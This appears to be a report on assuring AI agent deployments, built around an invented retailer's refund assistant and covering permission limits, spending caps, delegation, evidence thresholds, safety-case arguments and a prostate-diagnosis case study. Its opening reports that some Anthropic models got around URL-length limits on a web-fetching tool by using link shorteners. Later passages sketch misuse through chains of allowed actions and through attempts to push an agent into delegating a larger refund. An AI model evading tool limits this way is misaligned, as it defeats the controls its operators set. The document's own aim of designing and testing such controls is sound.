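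Software limits also fail when they check the wrong thing. Anthropic had limited the length of URLs that some of its models' web-fetching tools would accept, partly to block injection attacks, and several models got around the limits with link-shortening services. A retailer that blocks refunds above $50 but forgets to limit store credit makes a similar mistake. The retailer has to test each limit to show that it holds.

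Some limits are hard to write as fixed rules. For example, a server cannot recognise a promise as reliably as it can compare two numbers. IMDA accepts that a safeguard based on another model may work best for risks like harmful content, which can take many forms. It recommends more monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable. For statements to customers, approved wording seems better where practical, with a filter for everything else.

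### Rate and spending caps

A limit on each refund does not limit the total. A fault that issued a $50 refund every second would stay within the $50 limit but cost the retailer $180,000 an hour. The retailer therefore also needs caps on the number and total value of refunds over a given period.

The retailer can set the daily cap based on expected demand and how quickly staff notice errors. It expects 4,000 requests in 90 days, or about 44 a day. Paying every one at the $50 maximum would cost roughly $2,200 a day, so a daily cap of $2,500 leaves a little room. If staff need two working days to find a fault, one that begins on a Friday evening could run until Tuesday evening and cost $10,000. That equals 200 wrong payments of $50, about what the retailer was prepared to lose over the full 90 days. The retailer could lower the cap, check the totals at weekends, or have the system pause refunds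 automatically when they rise far above normal.

Each option has a drawback for customers. In the week after a holiday, a low cap would send honest customers to the staff queue. No cap will prevent all errors. Srivastava calculates that if each case has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 100 cases is 63%.

The World Economic Forum also recommends capping what the agent spends on its own operation. An agent that keeps calling the same tool can run up a large bill for model use even if it pays no refunds.

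### Chains of harmless actions

An assistant can cause harm through a sequence of actions that the permission table allows individually. Suppose the retailer later lets it change the email address on an account and send refunds as gift codes to that address. An impostor who has got into a customer's account asks for a change of address and then a refund. Staff could easily reverse the first action, and the second is within the $50 limit, but together they send the customer's refund to the impostor.

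Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets a developer approve a type of command in advance, such as downloading documentation from a certain site. In IMDA's account, a later command might start with the same download and then add an instruction to write a file. CodeBuddy can then ask for fresh approval, because the developer approved only the download.

Srivastava proposes judging the agent's whole sequence of steps against an "authority envelope", which specifies the tools and resources the agent may use, the reversibility class of each action, the class at which a person must approve, and the rules for memory and delegation. Under this approach, a forbidden step is still a violation when the final reply is correct, and a wrong reply does not mean that any step was forbidden.

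The retailer cannot write a rule for every sequence of actions, because eight actions already give 512 possible sequences of three. A more manageable method is to start from the outcomes that would do real harm and block the sequences that lead to them. A single rule requiring a supervisor's approval for any refund within seven days of a change of email address would be enough to stop the impostor. IMDA also suggests tracing how untrusted text can move through the system, which would show the retailer where a customer's words can reach the payment tool.

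### Delegation to other agents

An agent should not be able to delegate authority it does not have. Suppose the refund assistant can ask a finance agent for help, and the finance agent may pay suppliers up to $5,000. A customer who wants $200 could try to persuade the assistant to pass the request on. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, the finance agent could use only the permissions that both agents share, so it could still pay no more than $50. Srivastava adds a limit on how many times agents can pass a task along. IMDA extends the principle to people, advising as a rule of thumb that employees should not give an agent permissions they lack themselves.

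The rule is difficult to enforce with current systems. If the finance agent sends the payment under its own identity, the payment server applies that account's $5,000 limit and accepts the payment. The server can apply the lower limit only if the request includes a record, which neither agent can alter, showing that it began with the refund assistant. IMDA acknowledges that today's identity systems are mostly designed for a single user with fixed permissions, and that they work poorly when an agent acts for several people or creates other agents.

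The overlap rule also doesn't limit combined totals. If the refund assistant could start ten copies of itself, each with its own cap of $2,500 a day, the retailer could lose $25,000 in a day without any copy exceeding its authority. The payment service should count refunds from all copies against one shared cap.

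## Deciding how much evidence a decision needs

The retailer now knows which actions its assistant may take, but some of them need far more testing than others. If the assistant gives a customer the wrong delivery date, the customer may waste an afternoon at home. If it closes an account by mistake, the customer could lose years of order history and any store credit. A single standard of proof would be too strict for delivery dates or too weak for account closures.

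Most guidance therefore recommends proportionate evidence. The retailer should test more deeply, run more trials and use more independent testers when a failure could do more harm, reach more people or money, or be harder to undo. A simple version has three tiers (the details are invented):

| Tier | Example | Evidence before launch | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tells a customer when a parcel will arrive | 30 graded conversations | The support team |
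| Middle | Pays refunds of up to $50 | Enough trials to meet a threshold set in advance; attempts to get past the payment limits | A separate team |
| High | Closes accounts for suspected fraud | The same with stricter thresholds; a test of whether staff catch planted errors | An independent department or an outside auditor |

These tiers determine how much the retailer must know before it allows an action at all, unlike Dayos's tiers for IT tickets, which determined who approves each action. A system takes the tier of its most dangerous action, unless the retailer authorises actions separately. For example, the retailer could launch order tracking on light evidence and leave the payment tool off until the refund tests are finished. The World Economic Forum recommends a similar order for whole organisations, starting with work where errors are minor and reversible and people already agree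 on what counts as a good result.

Srivastava puts a consequence in the strictest class if it is either severe or irreversible. Read literally, this includes the wrong delivery date, because the customer can't recover an afternoon spent waiting. A workable rule would probably put irreversible harm in that class only above some minimum size.

### Rating the harm before crediting safeguards

The tier should depend on inherent consequence, which is how bad a failure could be if no safeguards are counted. A rating that already counts the safeguards can prevent anyone from testing them. For example, if a supervisor approves each account closure the assistant proposes, the team might rate the system as low-risk because a person makes the decision. Nobody then has to check how well the supervisor reviews the proposals. If the supervisor approves them all without reading them, the rating is wrong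 and no test will reveal the error.

A similar argument has arisen over hiring by the US government. The rules for federal agencies are in Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memo requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

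In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which advises agencies on hiring, told them that AI used to evaluate applicants usually falls outside this category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's reasoning that the AI's output generally isn't a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting it. OPM adds that the exemption comes from this review, which supplies the decision's own justification, and that human oversight alone is not enough.

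This distinction is reasonable if the official reviews each case independently. But an official with 300 applications and a ranked list may simply accept the ranking, and the low rating means that nobody has to run the tests that could reveal this. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that AI summaries and recommendations would probably strongly influence who gets the job, yet the tools would be exempt from the minimum precautions.

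It can be unclear whether a limit on a system is part of its authority or a safeguard. Srivastava rates the harm possible under the system's intended authority, so an assistant with no tool for closing accounts need not be rated for wrongful closures. The $50 refund limit is harder to classify because it holds only if the payment service enforces it every time. The retailer could rate a wrong refund at $50, but decide how hard to test the limit based on what it would pay out if the limit failed, such as $2,000 for a television.

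Under this order, a company that has invested in good safeguards initially gets the same rating as a careless one, which might seem unfair. It gets credit once it has shown that the safeguards work, because the risk owner decides on the residual risk. A limit in ordinary software also takes less effort to test than a language model's judgement.

### Four degrees of independence

People who build a system have reasons to hope that it passes, and they tend to test for the problems they already thought of. Srivastava distinguishes four degrees of separation between them and whoever produces the evidence:

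| Degree | Who produces the evidence | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or runs the system | The support team grades its own assistant |
| I1 | A separate team in the same reporting line | A quality team that also reports to the head of customer support |
| I2 | A function with its own reporting line | Internal audit, which reports to the board |
| I3 | An outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome | An auditor whose fee is the same whatever it finds |

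Srivastava does not allow a case to rest on I0 evidence alone where a failure could have high consequences. Vought requires an independent reviewer for the impact assessment of each high-impact use, but the reviewer can be anyone in the agency who took no part in developing the system, which could mean a colleague at I1.

The outside degree of independence is hard to reach because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract depends on the retailer commercially, even if this year's fee is fixed. Reviewers also need competence. An outsider who has never read the refund policy may miss a wrong decision that a support employee would notice at once. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, written for banks, says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on who the reviewers report to. It looks for reviewers with expertise, enough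 independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made. Standing matters because an internal auditor adds little if the head of support can ignore their objections, whatever the reporting line.

### How many clean trials a threshold needs

An acceptance threshold is the highest failure rate the retailer will tolerate. To show that the system meets it, the retailer needs a test large enough to rule out a higher rate with reasonable confidence.

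The simplest calculation covers a test with no failures. Suppose the assistant mishandles a fraction p of requests, and the retailer tries n requests that are independent of each other. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

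| Clean trials | The failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If no trial fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure give a bound of roughly 1%, and a bound one-tenth as large takes about ten times as many trials.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 29 clean trials, the true rate could be zero or 9%. The 95% describes how reliably the test catches bad systems. A system that fails at least 10% of the time would pass all 29 trials less than one time in 20. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real requests, which needs a separate argument. The trials also need to differ from one another, because 299 copies of one request with the names changed are closer to one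 trial than to 299.

Srivastava requires setting the threshold before the test. If the retailer ran 299 clean trials and then decided that 1% was tolerable, it would have fitted the standard to the result. When the upper bound is above the threshold, the claim remains unresolved, and Srivastava says nobody should read that as safe.

### Setting the threshold from a tolerated loss

The threshold itself should come from how much harm the organisation is willing to accept. Take a second, larger retailer in Europe, again with invented figures. Its assistant decides 20,000 refunds a month, and each error costs either the retailer or a wrongly refused customer 50 euros. The retailer will tolerate losses of 2,000 euros a month, or 40 errors:

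threshold = tolerated loss ÷ (number of refunds × loss per error) = 2,000 ÷ (20,000 × 50) = 0.2%

The formula for clean trials then gives 1,497. Allowing one failure would raise the requirement to about 2,370 trials, and the retailer should decide in advance whether to do so. Requiring a perfect run is strict, because an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, half the threshold, would complete 1,497 trials without an error only about 22% of the time. A retailer that can run more trials would do better to plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

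Safeguards can reduce the number of trials once someone has tested them. Srivastava splits the expected loss per request into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the size of the harm. So far the calculation has assumed that every error leads to harm. If a test shows that staff correct at least half of all errors before anyone loses money, the threshold doubles to 0.4% and the number of clean trials falls to 748. (If each of the two results holds with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90%, so a careful retailer would make each test a little stricter.)

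The 2,000 euros is an average, so even at an error rate of exactly 0.2%, the retailer would lose more than that in nearly half of all months. If a faulty update made the assistant misjudge every refund for a weekend, about 1,330 in all, the retailer would lose nearly 67,000 euros. No number of clean trials before launch can rule this out, because those trials tested the old configuration. Srivastava therefore asks for at least one severe but plausible scenario for any system that acts at scale, and does not accept a good average as a substitute. Here the retailer would have to rely on spending caps and quick detection to limit such a loss.

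### Why a pilot needs a second limit

Suppose the European retailer starts with a pilot of 1,000 refunds and keeps the same budget of 2,000 euros. The budget still covers 40 errors, now 4% of refunds, and the retailer needs only 74 trials without an error to support that threshold. A pilot seems attractive because the retailer can start quickly with little evidence and learn from real requests.

Each customer in the pilot may still face a 4% chance of an error, 20 times the risk in the full service. Limiting the pilot to 1,000 customers doesn't help a customer who wrongly loses 50 euros, because the budget controls the total loss but not how it is distributed among individuals. Srivastava similarly notes that partial releases, which expose only a small percentage of users, limit the scale of the harm but do not block the way it happens.

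The retailer therefore also needs a limit per person, and should use whichever limit is stricter. It might decide that no request should have more than a 0.5% chance of error, perhaps because its own staff make errors at about that rate. The pilot would then need 598 clean trials instead of 74. The full service would still need 1,497, because the budget is the stricter limit above 8,000 refunds a month.

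There is still a good case for running a pilot. If staff check all 1,000 pilot refunds and find no errors, they have shown on real requests that the error rate is below 0.3%. Gathering the same evidence safely in the full service would involve many more customers.

M-25-21 exempts pilots from the minimum practices for high-impact AI if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. The agency must still apply the practices where it can. Letting people choose partly answers the objection about individual risk, but only if they know what the risk is, and a person who urgently needs a benefit may not feel free to decline.

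### How existing rules set proportion

None of the main official rules specifies how many trials the retailer should run. They differ mostly in what makes a system deserve more scrutiny.

American bank regulators base the scrutiny a model needs on its materiality. SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, says materiality depends on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, measured for example by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is how important the model's job is, so a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier. A material model needs rigorous testing and oversight, but the bank may only have to list an immaterial one and watch for signs that it is becoming material.

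The term "inherent risk" in SR 26-2 can confuse readers from safety engineering. It mostly concerns how the bank built the model, including its complexity, assumptions and data, so it is closer to the chance of failure than to inherent consequence.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, though it says banks should choose suitable controls for such systems themselves. A bank with a refund assistant could borrow the idea of materiality, but could not claim that the guidance covers the assistant. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, notes that the guidance is not enforceable and is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but had not yet done so when CRA's *Model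 Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared on 9 July.

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems mainly by use. It bans some practices outright, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, and requires certain others to be open about being AI. After an amendment in July 2026, the timetable in early December 2026 is:

| Class | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
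| Prohibited | Social scoring; making intimate images of people without their consent | February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the bans added by the amendment |
| High-risk, listed uses | Hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated products | AI safety components of certain products that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
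| Everything else | Spam filters | No duties specific to the class |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both high-risk dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists examples of high-risk uses and warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the date for the new bans. The law firm COBALT confirms that the transparency duties kept their original date.

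An ordinary refund assistant would probably fall under the transparency duties, so it would have to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI. Beyond that, its class gives the retailer little guidance on how much evidence is needed. The class also depends little on scale. A hiring tool is high-risk whether it screens ten applicants or ten thousand. Under the amended Act, providers can adjust their quality management to the size of their organisation, provided they keep the required level of protection. This eases the burden on small firms, but their hiring tools can do as much harm to each applicant as a large firm's.

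M-25-21 sorts AI uses into only two classes, according to how far a decision depends on the AI. High-impact uses need testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators, human oversight, a way to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. Someone must also sign to accept the risk. In the memo, Vought asks for precautions in proportion to the expected risk, but sets no failure rates and leaves the amount of testing to the agency. The memo remained the reference point in late 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised Department of Homeland Security policy that uses the memo's definition of high-impact AI.

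British safety law, by contrast, requires more than meeting a threshold. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The classic statement of this test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner died when part of a mine roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal compared the risk with the cost, time and trouble of averting it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

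Britain's Health and Safety Executive also sets limits on the risk to each person. As a guideline, it treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in almost all circumstances. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and applies the ALARP test most strictly between these levels. The pilot needed the same combination of a limit for each individual and a judgement about the total.

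Under ALARP, the European retailer would still have to consider further precautions after the assistant has passed its test. Suppose an extra check costs 500 euros a month and would cut losses from 1,500 euros to 300. The retailer should add it, even though 1,500 euros is already within the budget. If the check cost 1,400 euros, it would cost more than the 1,200 it saved, but a strict ALARP test might still require it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the saving. This much caution makes sense for injuries but seems excessive when the retailer is only protecting its own money, and customers' losses call for a level between the two.

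### When teams rate their own systems too low

All of these schemes give a team a reason to rate its own system low, because a high rating brings more work and a later launch. Some evidence from American agencies suggests that this happens, though it is hard to interpret. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the April 2026 deadline, when they had to apply the minimum practices to high-impact uses or stop those uses. In its updated list, the Environmental Protection Agency changed an AI records system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at one laboratory. The changes exempted these systems from the requirements.

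The timing is suspicious, but the new ratings may be correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is unlikely to be the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Other agencies accepted the burden of a high-impact rating. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, reported on its precautions for 90 deployed high-impact uses and took four others out of operation.

FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 federal AI uses and finds that agencies differ substantially in how many they call high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses in the same official list, and another 110 that agencies rated lower even though they belonged to a category presumed to be high-impact. Nobody can tell how many of those 110 decisions were right unless someone rates the uses again.

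One remedy is to start with a high rating and make the team argue for a lower one. M-25-21 does this for a list of uses that includes federal employment decisions. To rate a particular use lower, an official must send written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision at any time. The agency must also publish a summary. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that decides its system is not high-risk, even though its use is listed, must document its assessment before the system goes on sale and register the system in a public database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement in a simpler form, and national authorities can still ask for the assessment. The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on the classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. These may leave providers less room to interpret the rules in their own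 favor.

The team could also avoid a higher tier by dividing a system into small parts. Five assistants that each pay a few refunds might all rate low, even though they run on the same model and would fail together. The World Economic Forum warns that one flaw in a shared model can spread to every agent built on it, and the Federal Reserve tells banks to assess models in aggregate as well as individually. The retailer should add up the refunds from all five assistants before it rates any of them.

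Making a high rating less burdensome would also help. In its memo narrowing the high-impact category for hiring, OPM reminded agencies that the label does not prevent them from using a system. Vought encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. If the retailer has already tested its payment limits for one assistant, the team behind the next one could reuse much of that evidence and would have less reason to understate the risk.

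These remedies still depend on whoever can grant exceptions. MeriTalk reports that the revised Homeland Security policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including bans on certain uses, as long as the waiver complies with the law and government-wide policy. There is also little evidence on whether presumptions or published reasons make ratings more accurate. The retailer could check its own ratings with little effort by having someone from another department rate a sample of systems from their permission tables alone, without seeing the team's rating or its list of safeguards. If the team's ratings were nearly always lower, the retailer would know that it had a problem with its ratings.

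## Writing the claims and the argument

Once the retailer has set its thresholds, it can write down what the evidence has to show. "The assistant is safe" is useless as a claim because no test result could prove it false. If graders found ten wrong refunds, the head of customer support could reply that an assistant that makes ten small mistakes is still safe.

A claim that a test can refute names a subject, a configuration, a scope, a property, a threshold and a period. Suppose the retailer calls the configuration it plans to launch "version 14" (the details are invented). It could replace "the assistant is safe" with three claims:

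- From 1 March to 29 May 2027, version 14 of the assistant pays a refund that the written policy forbids on fewer than 1 in 100 English requests for up to $50.
- Over the same period and requests, version 14 refuses a refund that the policy allows on fewer than 1 in 200.
- Over the same period, the payment service connected to version 14 refunds no more than $50 on any order, whatever the assistant sends it.

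An assistant that refused everyone would never pay a forbidden refund or exceed the limit, so it would violate only the claim about wrongful refusals. Some claims also take more evidence to disprove than others. One payment of $51 would disprove the claim about the payment service. One forbidden refund would not disprove a claim of "fewer than 1 in 100", but 30 in a test of 1,000 requests would leave little doubt that it was false.

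In *AI-GRACE*, a proposed method for deploying AI agents, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) also ask for the test method, the workload and the treatment of uncertainty. Workload matters because an assistant that perfectly handles one request at a time may fail when 200 customers write at once.

Statements about test results need the same care. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) points out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. It proposes replacing "passed N tests" with N successive successes and no other failures. Otherwise the retailer could keep testing until 299 requests in a row succeeded, and then report only those.

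Lee and colleagues, mostly at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, sort claims about AI systems into three types. An assertion-based claim is that the system is acceptable, either outright or compared with something else, such as the staff it replaces. A constraint-based claim holds only within stated limits, like the claims about English requests above. A capability-based claim relies on something the system cannot do.

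A capability-based claim should state what prevents the action. "The assistant cannot close accounts" might mean that it has no tool for closing them, or that the model has been trained to refuse. The retailer can confirm that the tool is missing by checking the permissions. It can only test refusals by trying to get around them, and no number of failed attempts proves that the next one will fail.

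### Dividing the main claim

The main claim, that version 14 is acceptable for these refunds, is too broad to test directly. The retailer could divide it by hazard, with a sub-claim for each thing that could go wrong, such as the assistant paying a forbidden refund, refusing one it should pay, or revealing another customer's address. Or it could divide the claim by stage of the workflow, with sub-claims that the language check sends each conversation to the right place, the database returns the right order, the assistant applies the policy correctly, the payment service pays the approved amount, and the reply tells the customer what happened.

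Dividing the argument by hazard tends to miss hazards that nobody thought to list. The small refund tree at the start, for example, left out wrongful refusals. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for evidence that the list is complete and that the main claim follows from its parts. Even if the list is complete, five hazards that each affect fewer than 1 in 100 customers could together affect almost 5 in 100, which may be more than the retailer would accept.

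Dividing by stage tends to miss mismatches between stages. Suppose the database correctly returns the date when an order left the warehouse, and the assistant correctly allows 30 days from the date it is given. Both stages pass their own tests. But the policy's 30 days start at delivery, so a customer whose parcel took a week loses seven days. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robotics survey, also describes how parts that work individually can fail together because they rely on incompatible assumptions.

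The retailer can use one way of dividing the argument to check the other. It might divide the argument by hazard, then go through the workflow and ask how each stage could cause each hazard. A stage that seems to cause none is worth checking again.

### Harm from correct behaviour

Both divisions start from something going wrong, but the assistant can also do harm by working exactly as intended. Suppose the refund policy limits each customer to three refunds a year to deter fraud. Customers who buy clothes to fit over a medical device may return far more than others because sizes are hard to judge. Human staff may have quietly made exceptions for them, but the assistant has no authority to do so. It refuses every request past that limit, and graders who compare its decisions with the policy mark every refusal as correct.

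Srivastava keeps harm from intended behaviour separate from the expected loss caused by failures, since reducing the failure rate would not reduce that harm. The retailer therefore needs a claim about the policy itself, for example that under the three-refund rule, customers of its adapted clothing range are refused at no more than 1.2 times the rate for other customers. If a test refutes that claim, the retailer has to change the rule or let staff make exceptions again, because a more accurate assistant would only apply the rule more consistently.

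### Types of argument and evidence

Lee and colleagues distinguish five main types of argument (the examples here are invented):

| Type | Workplace example | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative: several protections together are enough | A wrong refund must get past the policy check, the payment limit and a daily audit | All three rely on the same faulty order record |
| Comparative: the system does no worse than an accepted alternative | An agent sorts IT tickets as accurately as the help desk | The help desk's sample contained harder tickets |
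| Causal: the team found why failures happened and removed the cause | A staff chatbot misstated leave rules because it read an old handbook, now deleted | It still misstates the rules in a new test |
| Risk-based: the estimated risk is below a set limit | Misread invoices should cost $800 a month, and the firm accepts $2,000 | The estimate omits a faulty update that would affect every invoice |
| Normative: the system or its owner follows an accepted standard | The vendor of a tool for screening job applicants follows a standard for managing AI | The tool still rejects qualified applicants |

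The types of argument use different kinds of reasoning, so a reviewer should look for different weaknesses in each. A demonstrative argument is mostly deductive, so its conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the reviewer should check the premises. A comparative argument generalises from a sample, so the reviewer should ask how the sample was chosen. A causal argument picks the most plausible explanation, but a better one may be found later.

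Comparative arguments are appealing when nobody can say what the right answer is, as in Lee and colleagues' own study of tender assessment. In the 112 studies they reviewed, however, such arguments frequently left it unclear whether anyone had checked the system used for comparison. Showing that an AI system is no worse than staff gives little assurance if staff wrongly refuse one customer in ten.

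Normative arguments seem to be the weakest basis for a deployment decision. One of Lee and colleagues' examples depends almost entirely on the premise that no system following a certain framework poses an unacceptable risk. That premise would be very hard to prove. Compliance with a standard can still support a narrower claim, for example that the vendor keeps records of its model updates.

The categories overlap. Lee and colleagues, for example, place compliance with a framework under both risk-based and normative arguments. They also describe capability-oriented arguments, which support claims about what a system cannot do. The choice of label matters less than whether the label helps the retailer notice which premise needs support.

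Their taxonomy sorts evidence into seven families: tests and user studies, comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from operation, and studies of a model's inner workings. The refund case would mostly use graded requests and payment records. The retailer probably couldn't study the inner workings of the vendor's model, and wouldn't need to for $50 refunds. Many of the reviewed studies did not state how recent or independent their evidence was, and at most 10% linked claims to monitoring after launch.

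### A published case: prostate cancer diagnosis

In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to Paige Prostate Suite, software that examines images of prostate tissue. Three hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) were trying it out. Regulators had already approved it for use in Britain and Europe, and one part of it in the United States. Jia and colleagues argue that approval is not enough, because each hospital connects the software to different systems and uses it in its own way.

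They began with the clinical workflow. A clinician takes tissue samples, and the laboratory stains them and scans them into images. The software looks for cancer in each image and, if it finds any, marks the suspicious tissue and gives a Gleason grade, which describes how aggressive the cancer looks. The pathologist examines the images, can click an "AI button" to see the software's output, and makes the final diagnosis.

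A team with clinical, AI and safety expertise then went through the workflow with the prompts "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect", a method called SHARD. It found eight hazards and rated them on qualitative scales:

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Flags a benign slide as suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
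| Detects cancer but points to a benign spot | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Marks only part of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Marks benign tissue as well as the cancer | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Marks only benign tissue on a slide with cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Gives a different grade from the pathologist | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Delivers its output late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

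The grading hazard refers to a "different" grade rather than a wrong one because expert pathologists often disagree.

The top claim is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deploying the software there. The argument divides this claim by hazard into four sub-claims, on missed cancers, false alarms, partly incorrect output and late output, and then divides these by cause. For example, one lower claim is that the vendor's testing, user training, instructions and additional laboratory tests control the risk that the model misses a cancer.

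The analysis found at least one risk that came from the deployment. The hospital wanted patients' identities removed before images went to the software, so a result could be attached to the wrong patient. The hospital's IT specialists added a unique link for each patient to prevent this. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem, which is good evidence for starting with the workflow.

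There is much less evidence for the top claim. Every lowest-level claim in the diagram is marked "to be developed", because the evidence was meant to come from the wider trial and the hospital's safety teams. Jia and colleagues do describe slides from three patients on which the software made mistakes or disagreed with the pathologist. In one case, the software gave a Gleason score of 8 and the pathologist gave 7. These examples show that the hazards occur, but not how often.

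Jia and colleagues also assumed in their ratings that the existing controls were in place, before anyone had shown that those controls work. They did not assume that the pathologist would catch the error, yet training and instructions work only by changing what the pathologist does. In an earlier study, one pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the software had detected the cancer but highlighted a benign spot. The vendor has since added a map of all the suspicious tissue, and the team rated the severity of this hazard as negligible. That rating may be right, but it depends on pathologists using the map and continuing to search the rest of the slide. The team accepts that it would have to raise the rating if pathologists stopped searching.

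They acknowledge that their analysis is mostly qualitative and that they could not fully evaluate how well pathologists and the software work together. Two of the seven co-authors worked for the vendor at some point during the work, and Verrill led the trial. The top claim also lacks a software version, a period and a numerical threshold. A more testable claim might be that, with a named version of the software, fewer than 1 in 500 men whose samples contain cancer receive a benign diagnosis in the first year (the figure is invented).

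The trial's results followed in July 2026. According to the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), pathologists used the software on biopsies from more than 1,000 men. The software highlighted suspicious areas that were hard to spot or led to changed grades, and in a few cases this changed the treatment options offered. The announcement gives no rate of missed cancers or false alarms, so it is more direct evidence that the software can be useful than that the hospital's controls are sufficient.

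### Context, assumptions and defeaters

A top claim can include words like "sufficient" if the case defines them. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, do this for a simulation of British airspace in which researchers train AI air traffic controllers. Their top claim is that the simulation is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, and six context notes define the claim's terms. One limits the airspace to altitudes between 19,500 and 66,000 feet and excludes military aircraft unless they affect civil traffic. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the simulation meets the standard, and they use the unfinished case to identify the evidence they still have to produce. The prostate case can reasonably be read the same way.

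The prostate case also depends on an assumption, that pathologists will keep searching the whole slide. Anyone with a reason to doubt this can record it as a defeater, which is a reason why a claim might be false or its support might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds, which could affect the refund case like this:

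- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false: staff find 12 forbidden refunds among yesterday's 40.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence: the graders used last year's refund policy.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning: the graders were right, but the requests came from a holiday sale and may not resemble those in spring.

Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's proposed update of the traditional method. They want each step of the argument to be as close to a logical deduction as possible, so that gaps are visible. For example, the retailer's assumption that new requests will resemble the logged ones becomes a side claim that needs its own evidence. If nobody can support the claim yet, it stays in the diagram as a reminder that the evidence is missing.

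They also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they describe compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose the retailer wants to distinguish an assistant that pays forbidden refunds on 0.1% of requests from one that does so on 1%. The better assistant would get through 30 requests without a mistake 97% of the time, and the worse one 74% of the time, so a clean run of 30 has a weight of 0.13. For 299 requests the probabilities are 74% and 5%, and the weight rises to 0.87. If a clean test of an old configuration has no bearing on the new one, its weight is zero, however long the test. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend a rough judgement of low, medium or high instead of exact numbers, which seems sensible because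 the weight depends heavily on which failure rates the retailer compares.

The search for defeaters can include a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unacceptable. This team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. For each defeater, the retailer has to show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or knowingly accept the remaining doubt. Until the retailer does one of these, every claim above the defeater in the tree lacks support.

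Bloomfield and Rushby consider a belief justified only when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Nobody can prove that no such doubt remains about a language model, so the retailer can only show that it searched thoroughly for doubts and decided what to do about each one it found.

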